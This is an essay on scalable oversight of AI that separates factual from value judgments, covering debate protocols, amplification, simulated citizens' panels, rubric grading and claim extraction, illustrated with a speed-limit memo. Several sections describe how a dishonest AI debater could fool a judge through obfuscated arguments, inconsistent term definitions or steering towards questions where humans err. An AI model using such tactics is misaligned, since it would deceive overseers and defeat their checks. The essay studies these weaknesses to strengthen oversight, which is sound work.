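There were public hearings, and both sides called on ballistics experts. The facts were being studied nationally at the time. *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, a summary report from LESL, a laboratory at the National Bureau of Standards, describes work with the US Army's ballistics researchers to compare cartridges by their potential to incapacitate people. But people in Denver argued for or against particular bullets, which mixed what a bullet should accomplish with what each bullet would physically do. Hammond and Adelman thought that policymakers had ended up judging ballistics without being qualified to, while the ballistics experts were making policy and doing it poorly.

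Hammond and Adelman learned from the policymakers which properties of a bullet mattered: how well it stopped a person from returning fire, how likely it was to cause serious injury, and how likely it was to harm bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each property without having to say which one the city should use. Hammond and Adelman gave the three properties equal weight, combined the weights with the ratings, and identified a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them seriously or threaten bystanders. The police department and the city council accepted it, and the police began using it.

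Adelman later concluded from this and similar projects that policymakers should be responsible for judgments about what ought to be, and technical experts for judgments about what is or will be. An explicit calculation should then combine the two and show everyone what their judgments imply. The proposal for AI oversight is similar, but uses AI systems in place of the human experts.

The study is good evidence that splitting a question this way can resolve a deadlock. But it is limited as a test because the chosen bullet beat the old one on all three properties. Anyone who cared about those properties would have preferred it to the old bullet, whatever weight they gave to each, so the weights mattered only for choosing among the new candidates. The two sides had been arguing over a trade-off between stopping power and injury that they could largely avoid. In the speed-limit case, if every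 lower limit makes drivers' trips longer, checking the facts cannot reveal an option that is better for everyone.

The equal weights may also have been unequal in practice. Dhami and Mumpower report that the experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly confounded. If that means a bullet rated badly on one was nearly always rated badly on the other, then two thirds of the total weight went to practically a single property. The ratings were also expert judgments used in place of measured outcomes. The city's acceptance shows that both sides found the result reasonable, but it can't show that the ratings were accurate.

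Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981), in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, argue that such projects don't need to separate facts from values completely, which critics say is impossible. They would remove only blatant value judgments from the factual statements. Values that all the contending groups share can stay, and so can values too subtle to affect a practical decision. In Denver, for example, deciding what counts as a "serious injury" takes some judgment. On this view, that would cause trouble only if the police and their opponents drew the line in different places and the choice of bullet depended on where they drew it.

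### What choices alone can't reveal

Hammond and Adelman asked people what mattered to them. An AI developer might hope to skip that step and infer people's beliefs and weights from their verdicts, which developers already collect in large numbers.

Suppose an observer watches Ana vote on the speed limit before anyone has checked her estimate of how many deaths it would prevent. He varies the number of hours the limit would add to travel time and finds that she approves it up to 600,000 hours and rejects it above that. He can conclude that the number of deaths she expects it to prevent, multiplied by the number of hours she treats as equal to one life, is 600,000. She might expect it to prevent four deaths and value each life at 150,000 hours, or expect two and value each at 300,000. If the true figure is two deaths, she has made a factual error only in the first case, but the observer can't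 tell from her votes on this policy which case is true.

A wider range of choices would help. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of rational choice, a person's choices among enough different bets determine her probabilities exactly, and her weights up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. If Ana prefers a bet that pays $100 if road deaths fall to one that pays $100 if they rise, she must think a fall is more likely.

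That inference assumes that $100 is worth the same to her either way. When it isn't, economists call her utility state-dependent, a complication Mongin explicitly sets aside. Someone who thinks a rise and a fall equally likely, but would value the money twice as much after a fall, will choose the same bets as someone who values the money equally in both cases and thinks a fall twice as likely as a rise. Only the product of probability and weight affects the choice, so an observer can raise one, lower the other to match, and explain every choice just as well.

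Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem gets much worse if the observer can't assume that people choose rationally. They describe a person by a reward function, which captures what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. An AI system sees only the actions. They prove that any reward function fits any behavior, given a suitable planner, because there is always a planner that produces the observed behavior and doesn't depend on the reward.

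A rational Ana who wants fewer deaths, for example, behaves exactly like an Ana who wants more deaths and always picks the option that serves her aims worst. More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the AI system knows her behavior and environment perfectly. Whatever the system does on her behalf, some reward function fits her behavior and makes the system fall short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible amount.

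Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By that measure, the perverse Ana is about as simple as the sensible one, because her description differs by little more than two minus signs. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as that Ana wants only to do whatever she actually does. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the proof, because program length depends on the programming language and one could design a language that favours the sensible Ana. Armstrong and Mindermann claim only that it holds for reasonable languages.

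They conclude that an AI system needs "normative assumptions", which observation can't supply, such as that people usually want what they say they want. They point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions. The shared assumptions rule out the perverse Ana, whom no council member would take seriously. They help less in the ordinary case, because an Ana who overestimates the deaths prevented and an Ana who puts a high value on life are both believable, and no shared assumption about human nature favours one over the other.

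### What asking adds

The obvious remedy is to ask Ana how many deaths she expects, because no number of votes on the limit can separate her estimate from her weight. If she honestly answers four, her weight must be 150,000 hours, and the observer knows that her estimate needs correcting.

The answer still depends on the normative assumption that Ana's stated belief is the one behind her vote. Ellsworth and Ross's death penalty survey is a reason not to take this for granted. There is similar evidence about weights. Psychologists in Hammond's tradition infer a person's weights from a series of judgments and then compare them with the weights the person reports. In one such study, 81 British judges made bail decisions on 41 hypothetical cases, which differed in features such as the seriousness of the offence, and then ranked the features by importance. Dhami and Mumpower report that in early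 studies people could not accurately state their own weights. People did better in later experiments that asked them to pick their own set of weights from several. An overseer may likewise find it easier to recognise her position, or to answer a break-even question, than to produce a number unprompted.

The bail study also suggests a way around the identification problem. The researchers wrote the facts of each case themselves, so differences between the judges' decisions could not come from different beliefs about those facts. A developer could do the same with invented memos, each giving a fixed number of deaths prevented and hours lost. If Ana approved the memos with fewer than 150,000 hours lost per death prevented and rejected the rest, the developer could infer that she weighs one death at about 150,000 hours. This works only if she accepts the stated facts and doesn't substitute her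 own.

Some disagreements arise because people apply their weights inconsistently, even when their beliefs and weights match. In experiments that the psychologist Berndt Brehmer reviewed in 1976, pairs of people with conflicting ways of judging worked through a series of problems together. Their methods became more alike, but they kept disagreeing because each person became less consistent in applying the new method. Inconsistency came to account for more of the conflict than the remaining differences in method. Two overseers could therefore have the same estimates and weights and still rate a memo differently. A calculation removes this source of conflict because it applies the stated weights the same way every time.

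Comparing the calculation with an overseer's verdict is also a useful check. If Ana says she expects a limit to prevent four deaths and counts a life as 150,000 hours, we would expect her to approve it even if people lose 400,000 hours. If she rejects it, she may have misjudged her weights or applied them carelessly, or she may care about something that isn't on the list.

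## Debate: narrowing a dispute to one question for a person

Once Ana and Dev accept that a lower speed limit would prevent two deaths a year, each has only one comparison left to make. But that estimate may rest on thousands of records and calculations, and no council member has time to check them all. Researchers working on the theory of debate have studied how few of these steps a person must check if two AI systems argue about the rest.

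### Checking a single step

Suppose an AI system, the prover, claims that the limit would prevent at least two deaths a year, and writes out its argument in 1,000 numbered steps. Most steps are routine, such as step 212, which wrongly turns 40 deaths in ten years into an average of five a year. Others need judgment, such as step 640, which treats a study of another town as a fair guide to this city. A second system, the critic, either accepts the argument or names one step as faulty. The judge then looks at that step and the earlier results it uses. If the critic names step 212, the judge divides 40 by ten, gets four, and declares the critic the winner. If the step had been right, the prover would have won.

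The judge doesn't have to read the other 999 steps. If the conclusion is wrong, at least one step must fail to follow from the steps before it, and a capable critic trying to win will name that step. When the judge checks step 212, she can also take the figure of 40 deaths as given, because the critic could have named the step that produced it instead.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) analyses this procedure mathematically. It also describes a version in which the prover states only the position it had reached halfway through the argument, and the critic picks the half that contains the mistake. The two repeat this on the faulty half until one step is left, which takes ten rounds for an argument of 1,024 steps.

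### Human judgment as an oracle

In the 2023 model, the argument is the record of a computer following instructions in ordinary language, such as a plan for reviewing traffic studies. Some steps are mechanical, but others need an outside answer, which comes from an "oracle", a black box that answers yes or no to any question. The oracle mainly stands for human judgment. When the judge asks it something only a person can answer, she makes a human-judgment query, which puts one question to a person.

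The main theorem is that the number of oracle queries the judge needs does not grow with the length of the argument. When the prover writes everything out, the judge needs at most one query, because she checks only one step. The debaters do only slightly more work than it would take to carry out the instructions once. An honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing power, even if its opponent has no limit, whereas the original 2018 proofs gave the debaters unlimited computing power.

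This result depends on the critic. Computer scientists already had methods for a single powerful but untrusted prover to convince a weak checker that a very long calculation is correct. But those methods need an exact mathematical description of every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that they fail in general when some steps consult a black box. Nobody has such a description for deciding whether one town is a fair guide to another. With a critic, the judge doesn't need one, because she can ask a person about the disputed step.

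The theorem also needs strong assumptions. A person with enough time must be able to check the whole argument step by step, which rules out forecasts based on patterns that a system recognises but can't explain. The debaters must be able to predict how people would answer each query, since they work through the argument without asking anyone. In the model, whatever result the instructions produce with the oracle's answers counts as correct. If people wrongly think that two towns are comparable, an honest prover will build that mistake into its estimate, and the judge will approve the estimate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open the problem of what debate can guarantee when the oracle is sometimes wrong.

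People answer queries only during the debaters' training. After deployment, the debate still runs, but without human answers, and users trust the prover's answer unless the critic finds a flaw. The speed-limit memo could therefore reach the council before anyone has judged its contents. Any judgment in it about the value of drivers' time would be the system's prediction of what raters would have said.

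### When people give different answers

People often disagree, and the same person may answer differently on another day. To allow for this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider an oracle that answers yes with some probability, which the prover must state. In their example, the prover reviews whether caffeine helps students learn and is told to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. It leaves one study out and predicts that three quarters of people would find that study flawed. If the critic objects, the judge asks a number of raters, and the prover wins if the share who find the study flawed is close enough to three quarters.

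Small errors can now add up without any single step looking wrong. Suppose a conclusion needs a yes to each of 100 questions, and people are certain to say yes every time. If a prover understated each probability by one point, giving 99%, the calculated chance of 100 yeses would fall from 100% to about 37%.

The theorem for varying answers requires a limit on this effect, called a Lipschitz condition. If the probability of a yes shifts by at most some amount on every question, the probability of the final result must shift by less than K times that amount. In the example, a shift of one percentage point moved the result by 63 points, so K would have to be more than 63. The number of queries the judge needs grows with the square of K but not with the length of the argument. If a procedure heavily amplifies small errors, K can be as large as the number of steps, and the saving disappears.

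The number of answers the judge needs doesn't grow, but it can still be very large. In the published protocol, she has to measure the share of yes answers to within a fraction of a percentage point, so she collects 192 × (150K)² × ln(100) answers to the disputed question, or about 20 million when K is 1. The constants seem to be there to make the proof work, so a practical version might need far fewer answers, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

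The theorem also may not apply when people disagree about values. It covers only questions on which the whole procedure would return yes more than two thirds of the time or less than one third. Suppose the verdict on the memo depends on whether preventing one death is worth 200,000 hours of drivers' time, and 60% of raters think it is. The procedure would approve the memo 60% of the time, so the theorem would give no guarantee. The developers could have the procedure poll many raters and follow the majority, but deciding that a majority of raters should settle the trade-off is itself a value judgment.

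### Twenty-three bits

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's effort by the number of bits (zeros and ones) she has to inspect. They represent a calculation as a circuit, which is a network of simple gates. Each gate takes in two bits and puts out one. An AND gate, for example, puts out 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. The prover writes down the output of every gate, and the critic names one gate that it considers wrong. The judge reads the number of that gate, then its claimed output and its two inputs. The number of bits she inspects is therefore at most

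log2(number of gates) + 3

If a circuit has 2^20 gates (about a million), the gate's number takes 20 bits and the judge inspects at most 23. For a circuit 1,024 times as large, with over a billion gates, the limit is only 33. The limit can't be much lower, because if the answer depends on every bit of the input, she must inspect at least log2 of the input's length. The paper also proves that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, she needs to inspect only a number of bits proportional to that logarithm.

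The judge uses 20 of these 23 bits only to find the disputed point, and the other three to check a piece of logic that requires no judgment. Everyone in this model knows the exact function that the circuit computes, and the circuit includes no queries to a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effect of queries about human values on this total as an open problem, and they assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Their result is good evidence that debaters can lead a judge to the disputed point with few bits, but that point may still be very hard to judge.

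### Where the value judgment goes

The 2023 theorem limits the number of queries to an oracle but does not separate factual queries from evaluative ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the oracle to include search results, sensor readings and data from other software as well as human judgment. The theorem would treat the question of whether more than three people died on a certain road last year in the same way as the question of whether preventing a death is worth 200,000 hours of drivers' time. It therefore does not prove that the proposal works, with AI systems handling the facts and a person answering the one value question that remains. This reading is an inference from the definition of the oracle, not a conclusion that the paper draws.

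So a procedure with very few queries can still include the decisive value judgment. Suppose step 990 of the memo's argument is that preventing a death is worth 200,000 hours. If the critic challenges this step, the judge must make the whole remaining value judgment, which the debate has not made any easier. If the critic expects most raters to accept the step, it has no reason to raise a challenge. The memo then passes, and an overseer like Ana, who would have rejected step 990, never learns that the argument included it.

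The Lipschitz condition doesn't detect this either. K measures how much small shifts add up, not how much depends on a single answer, so a verdict that depends entirely on one question has a K of about 1, which is close to the easiest case.

Developers could add the missing separation by having the instructions label each query as factual or evaluative and send every evaluative one to the council, even if the critic doesn't object to it. The theorem allows this, but the labels have to be correct, and the theorem includes no method for assigning them.

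The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has sketched a safety case based on debate. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) The sketch avoids the problem by covering only questions about AI research and development and excluding any that involve value judgments. It also describes how a debater can get a false argument past a judge who sees only one part of it, by defining the same term differently in different subclaims. In the memo, "serious injury" could mean a hospital stay in the step about how bad such injuries are, and any visit to a doctor in the step that counts them. Each step would look fine by itself. Some protocols catch this by questioning separate copies of a debater and penalising inconsistent answers.

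### Verdicts that hinge on one answer

Debate works only if the two systems are about equally capable and at least one has a reason to tell the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can count on both conditions, so they look for ways to check a single prover without a critic. They start from a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method can work for every calculation that uses an oracle. Some results change if even one of the oracle's answers is wrong, and without a critic to point to the wrong answer, the judge would have to check them all.

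Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only "robust" calculations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. In one of their protocols, the prover uses cryptography to commit to a full list of questions and answers, which it can't alter later, and then proves that the list leads to the claimed result. The judge picks some answers at random and checks them with the oracle.

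Suppose the result holds even if up to 5% of the answers are wrong. If more than 5% are wrong, a random sample of 60 will include at least one wrong answer about 95% of the time. The sample needs to be larger when the result can tolerate a smaller share of errors, but not when the argument is longer.

One defense of this assumption is that people make mistakes, so a result that a few mistaken answers could overturn doesn't mean much. Developers can make a result more robust by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. The assumption is reasonable for many factual subclaims. For example, an estimate of deaths prevented that draws on 40 traffic studies should hold up despite a mistake about one of them.

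Robustness is a sensible requirement for the factual subclaims but a poor one for the verdict on the memo as a whole. If the memo's argument uses 10,000 answers and one of them settles the trade-off between deaths and hours, changing 0.01% of the answers reverses the verdict. A random sample of 60 would include that answer only 0.6% of the time. Asking again would help if a rater had misread the question, but Ana and Dev would give opposite answers however often someone rephrased it. Depending on one answer doesn't seem to make the verdict meaningless, because when the facts are settled and the trade-off is close, a verdict should depend on how people weigh deaths against hours.

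### Flaws that nobody can find

The 2023 protocol requires the prover to write out its whole argument, which may be far too long. In recursive debate, the prover instead splits its claim into a few subclaims, the critic picks one to challenge, and the prover splits that one. They repeat this until they reach a question simple enough for a person to answer, so most of the argument never has to be written.

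This saving creates a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest prover can split a false claim so that one of the parts must be wrong but neither debater can work out which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a number that is the product of two very large primes. The prover claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. The critic can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, which means that one of the claims about the ranges is false. But to identify the false claim, the critic would have to find a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. It has to guess, probably wrongly. The problem also arose outside mathematics, in earlier experiments with debate by Beth Barnes.

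The 2026 paper's answer is to change the critic's job. The critic becomes an estimator, which gives probabilities and no longer has to find the flaw:

1. The prover answers the main question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims. The estimator gives probabilities for these, including how likely they are to be true together.
3. The prover can bet that the estimator's earlier probability was too high or too low, compared with what the new ones imply. It gains points if it is right about the direction and loses points if it is wrong.
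4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the two systems repeat the process on it.
5. In the last round, a person answers the question that is left, and that answer decides the prover's final bet.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, of which exactly one is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while assigning no chance to all ten being true. These estimates are consistent and imply that the main claim is false. The prover must then pick a subclaim on which the estimator is badly wrong. It will probably pick a true one, where the estimator is off by only ten points, and if it repeats the tactic, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from hiding the flaw.

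Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average score low if the prover often answers wrongly. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. With ten subclaims, 2^(3q) is about a billion, so the method is practical only if each split has a few subclaims.

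Honest provers can also lose. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the main claim needs every one of them. A dishonest estimator can give the same probabilities as before, 90% for each subclaim and zero for all ten being true. It is wrong about the main claim, but the prover can again find an error of only ten points on any one subclaim. The protocol can't distinguish a sound argument of this kind from one with a hidden flaw, so it rejects both.

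To win, an honest prover needs what the paper calls a stable argument. If each subclaim has at most a small chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion is wrong must be no more than ρ (rho) times as large. For a claim that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. The paper's example of a more stable argument is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 40 of 60 studies do. The majority disappears only if at least ten of the 40 are wrong. If exactly ten are wrong, and each of the 40 is equally likely to be among them, then each study has a one in four chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. A lower ρ also makes training faster, because the number of debates developers must run to get a useful signal grows with ρ raised to the number of rounds. With three rounds, and ignoring constants, that is 64 debates for the drug claim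 and 1,000 for the claim that needs all ten subclaims.

An estimate of deaths prevented could be stable if many traffic studies support it, although Bowkis and colleagues warn that existing debate protocols have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share errors. But an argument can be stable even when its verdict depends on a value judgment. If the verdict needs only two subclaims, that the limit prevents at least two deaths and that preventing each death is worth 200,000 hours, then ρ is 2 and the argument counts as very stable.

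The theory is also still changing. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors found and corrected the error. The corrected guarantee is about average scores over many questions. It gives developers a reason to expect that training will reward correct answers, but an overseer can't use it to conclude that the debate about one particular memo reached the correct answer. The paper leaves it to future experiments to test how well its recommendations work for training language models.

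### Judges who are wrong in unknown places

Experiments are needed to measure how accurate real judges are, but the theory has to allow for some error. UK AISI expects random mistakes to cancel out during training. It worries more about systematic ones, such as the errors that Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, attribute to evaluators' biases. For example, if most people underestimate the danger of a certain kind of junction, asking more people won't correct the error.

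*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a protocol for this case. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε (epsilon) of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. The critic may declare people unreliable on any set of questions that makes up no more than that fraction. If the debate reaches one of those questions, the critic can replace the human answer with any other. The prover can win only with an argument that survives such replacements, at least when both systems have unlimited computing power. An argument that depends on one human judgment about a junction would fail if the critic could include that judgment in its set.

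The set would usually be too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of the critic before the debate starts and asking the copy, one question at a time, whether it would reject the human answer. The judge can test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. But the copy would have to foresee a great deal before the debate began, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid that.

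A low error rate also applies only to a particular collection of questions. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet. Trained debaters might steer towards strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%, and the judge would then be wrong most of the time. Irving notes that developers can see which questions the debaters produce, but may not know what the normal collection looks like. For either collection, the error rate remains an assumption.

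In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify that assumption by experiment, because many of the questions people would have to answer have no source of true answers to compare theirs with. He also doubted that many arguments could still hold after the critic replaced human answers. The questions that bear on one dispute may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so the critic could replace the human answers to all of them.

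Irving gave two replies to the first point. In some cases, a team of experts with plenty of time will give more accurate answers than an ordinary judge, and developers can use the difference to estimate the error rate, if they also know which set of questions to measure it on. Otherwise, they could choose ε by trial, raising it until the system could no longer make progress on the task they cared about and then lowering it a little. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate at which the system remains useful, but people's real error rate could be higher.

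His first reply works for questions whose answers take a lot of work to find. A team of traffic engineers could study a junction for a month and show that most people had misjudged it. The reply is much less convincing for questions that may have no true answer. One commenter on the safety case drew this distinction and put ethics in the second group, as something people have to settle by moral deliberation. A team could also spend a month on whether preventing a death is worth 200,000 hours, and its members might understand the trade-off better by the end. But if they still disagreed with Ana, that alone wouldn't show she had made an error. Developers could define an error as a departure from what she would say after long reflection and then measure her error rate, but Dev would have a different standard.

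If the critic can replace the answer to that one question, the prover can't establish that the memo is good advice, however strong its evidence about deaths and hours. The prover might still establish the factual subclaims if it has enough independent evidence for each. For a value-laden question this may be the right outcome, because it would leave the trade-off for the council to decide.

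## Amplification, rubrics and claim lists

In debate, a person looks at the part of the memo that a critic objects to. Other methods divide up the judgment without waiting for an objection. Amplification breaks the verdict into a tree of smaller questions, rubric grading breaks it into a list of scored criteria, and claim extraction turns the memo's text into a list of statements to check. An AI system can also just point out flaws and leave the overseer to judge the whole memo. Under any of these methods, the verdict still depends on whether preventing a death is worth 200,000 hours of drivers' time, but the methods differ in who decides this and whether anyone notices the decision.

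### A tree of questions

Amplification starts with an overseer who can't answer a question in the time she has. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a session from a 2023 AI safety course, describes giving her 100 assistants, who each research part of the question for 15 minutes and report back. If that isn't enough, each assistant gets 100 assistants too. That makes 10,100 assistants, who together do about 2,500 hours of work.

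Suppose the overseer of the speed-limit memo asks one assistant how many deaths the lower limit would prevent each year, and another how many hours drivers would lose. The first assistant asks his own assistants how many people die on the affected roads now and what happened in similar cities. From the assistants' answers, the overseer learns that the limit would prevent two deaths and that drivers would lose 400,000 hours. If she then decides for herself whether that is worth it, amplification has worked as the proposal intends, leaving the value judgment at the top of the tree with the person responsible for the verdict.

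But she could also delegate this question. No evidence would settle it, so the assistant who gets it has to use his own weights or guess hers. An assistant who thinks like Ana would answer no and one who thinks like Dev would answer yes, and either answer would look like the answer to a factual question. Weights can also enter further down. If the overseer asks whether the delay to drivers would be "acceptable", the assistant must decide how much delay is too much, and another assistant may apply a different standard to injuries. She can reduce this risk by asking only for quantities, such as deaths and hours.

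Training makes the problem harder to notice, because the AI system that plays the assistants learns to imitate the overseer's combined answers. If she decides in an early round that preventing a death is worth 200,000 hours, the system learns to give verdicts that assume this. In a later round she may ask it about a new road scheme and get an answer that already includes her old weight. That does no harm if she still holds that view and has the authority to decide for the city, but nobody asks her about the weight again.

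The experiments on amplification are little help here, because they mostly used questions without a value judgment. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network. Their system learned only from small steps, yet did about as well as one that learned directly from correct answers. OpenAI later had a model summarise a book in sections and then summarise the summaries until only one was left. Most of the results were good, according to *AGISF Week 4*, but the method could miss the overall plot.

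Ought, a non-profit, was the main organisation studying whether this works for difficult problems in general. It used the term "factored cognition" for breaking complex reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. It mainly asked whether workers who see only their own piece can together solve a problem that none of them understands. Ought also built Elicit, a search engine that divides research into such tasks and lets observers watch how people use them.

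The course summary still described Ought's question as open in 2023. Its author suspected that some tasks can't be divided, and cited a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a large online team of amateurs coordinated by grandmasters. This is a reason to doubt that amplification can produce good traffic forecasts. It matters less for the trade-off between deaths and hours, because one person can understand that trade-off in 15 minutes and 10,000 more assistants would not settle it.

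### Simulating the people who decide

A developer may face millions of value questions and can't take each one to a city council. Even one reasonably representative citizens' panel costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, as Leike (2023) pointed out in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested using language models to simulate such panels:

1. Developers collect value questions, such as how a chatbot should respond on a politically sensitive subject. They leave out mathematics and purely factual questions.
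2. They pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions, and record the discussions. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views.
3. They train a language model to imitate each participant, given that person's background.
4. When a new question arrives, copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate about it, and a voting rule or some other method combines their conclusions.

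The second step separates facts from values. AI assistants do as much of the research as possible and write a neutral briefing on the competing arguments and scientific uncertainties, so that people can concentrate on what matters to them. Leike admitted that assistants at the time were not truthful enough for this, though he expected them to improve soon.

Suppose 100 simulated residents read a briefing on the speed limit that includes the two deaths and 400,000 hours, and 52 of them side with Dev. The memo passes, but it would have failed if three of the 52 had been more like Ana. Leike recommends rerunning the simulation with a different mix of participants, which would show how much the result depends on the mix but not which mix is right.

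A simple majority vote tends to neglect a minority with a strong interest, such as people who live beside the most dangerous roads. Leike also considers quadratic voting, which lets people cast extra votes on the issues they care about most, with each extra vote on an issue using more credits than the last. Real people might secretly trade these votes, but developers can stop simulated people from doing so. Choosing between the two rules is itself a value judgment, and in this example it could decide the outcome.

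Leike thought the best test would be to compare the simulation's decisions with those of real panels, which is also the most expensive. He listed the lack of accountability as a drawback, because there is nobody to blame for a bad decision that no person made. He would keep people involved in every important decision, so the council should still vote on the speed limit. Simulated panels would be more useful for grading the thousands of practice memos that a developer might use in training.

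### Points for each criterion

In rubric grading, an answer either meets each criterion or doesn't. HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, is a large example. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model decides whether an answer meets each one, and a program adds up the points.

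*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the model agrees with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other, with a range of 55% to 75% for both. In the paper's analysis of 60,896 physician judgments on a subset of 34 criteria, physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. The rate was 28.0% when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, 13.4% when only the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% when there was neither kind of uncertainty. Clearer questions might therefore reduce disagreement, although gaps and ambiguity in the conversation explained only about 3% of the variation.

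The choice of grader also affects the marks. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, for all 11 models compared, GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than a grader calibrated to physicians did.

None of these figures measures agreement about how many points a criterion should be worth, because the HealthBench physicians in this analysis marked each criterion only as met or not met. Two physicians could agree on every mark and still disagree about whether a criterion deserves eight points or three.

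The usual score is a weighted share of the criteria:

score = points for the criteria met ÷ points for all the criteria

The table applies this to two memos, one recommending the lower speed limit and one recommending no change. Two invented authors use the same three criteria but give them different points.

| Criterion | First author | Second author | Lower limit | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
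| The recommendation reduces road deaths | 10 | 5 | met | not met |
| It adds no more than 100,000 hours of travel a year | 5 | 10 | not met | met |
| The memo gives a source for every estimate | 5 | 5 | met | met |
| **Score with the first author's points** | | | **75%** | **50%** |
| **Score with the second author's points** | | | **50%** | **75%** |

The grader makes the same marks in both cases, and every mark is correct. Which memo wins depends on the points each author assigned before either memo was written. Training a system on the first author's scores will make it favour lower limits, although nobody compared deaths with hours while grading.

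Such points also express trade-offs crudely, because the first criterion is worth the same whether the limit prevents two deaths or 20. A rubric author who agrees with Ana could write that a good recommendation takes at most 150,000 hours of people's time for each death it prevents. A grader could check that by arithmetic, but the criterion would then contain the value judgment, and the points would no longer show it. Medical rubrics raise a similar problem. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort HealthBench's criteria. By majority vote, the models classed 70.3% as normative, though they agreed with each other only moderately.

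*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes how developers now use rubric scores for training, especially on tasks with no checkable answer. People are also most likely to dispute the criteria's weights on those tasks. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI models write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions, based on a reference answer. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers set the weights for these labels by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

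A grader model then scored 16 attempts at each question, and training made the better attempts more likely. In a related experiment on HealthBench conversations, a model trained with rubrics scored 35.9%. Training with one overall mark instead of a rubric gave a score of 23.9%, or 31.7% when the grader also had a reference answer. The 31.7% score is the fairest comparison, since the rubrics came from reference answers too.

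The weights seemed to matter little. A model trained without the importance labels scored 38.8%, against 37.2% with them, and the best results came from having the grader read the rubric and give a single overall mark. But a grader without labels still weighs the criteria somehow, if only equally, and when it gives one overall mark, nobody can inspect the weights it used. Medical criteria may also conflict less often than those for the speed limit, because a good answer can often satisfy nearly all of them.

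Models that write rubrics may also choose weights that people would question. One of Gunjal and colleagues' sample rubrics concerns a patient with dangerously acidic blood. An answer gets five points for using the right formula and five for recommending a safe dose, though the patient would presumably care more about the dose. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which concerns AI-written clinical notes, a clinician and two models graded the importance of 20 facts. The models' consensus matched the clinician's grade on 14, but the clinician agreed with only three of the seven facts the models called critical. The sample is small and includes only one clinician, but it suggests that experts should review the weights as well as the criteria.

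### Lists of claims

Claim extraction takes factual subclaims from the memo's own text so that another program can search for evidence on each one. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research system that does the extraction. Suppose the memo includes the sentence "The city should lower the limit, which would prevent two deaths a year at a modest cost to drivers."

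1. Claimify uses a language model to remove whatever nobody could verify. It would probably remove the recommendation and the word "modest".
2. It checks whether the rest is ambiguous, for example about which roads the limit covers. If the surrounding text doesn't resolve the ambiguity, Claimify discards the whole sentence.
3. It rewrites what is left as claims that make sense on their own, such as "Lowering the speed limit [in the city] would prevent two deaths a year."

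Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. The source text supported 99% of the claims it extracted, and Claimify correctly identified whether a sentence contained a factual claim 91.8% of the time. These figures measure how faithfully Claimify extracts claims, not whether the claims are true. Human annotators found a factual claim in only 63% of the sentences, so even a perfect fact-checker would have nothing to check in the other 37%.

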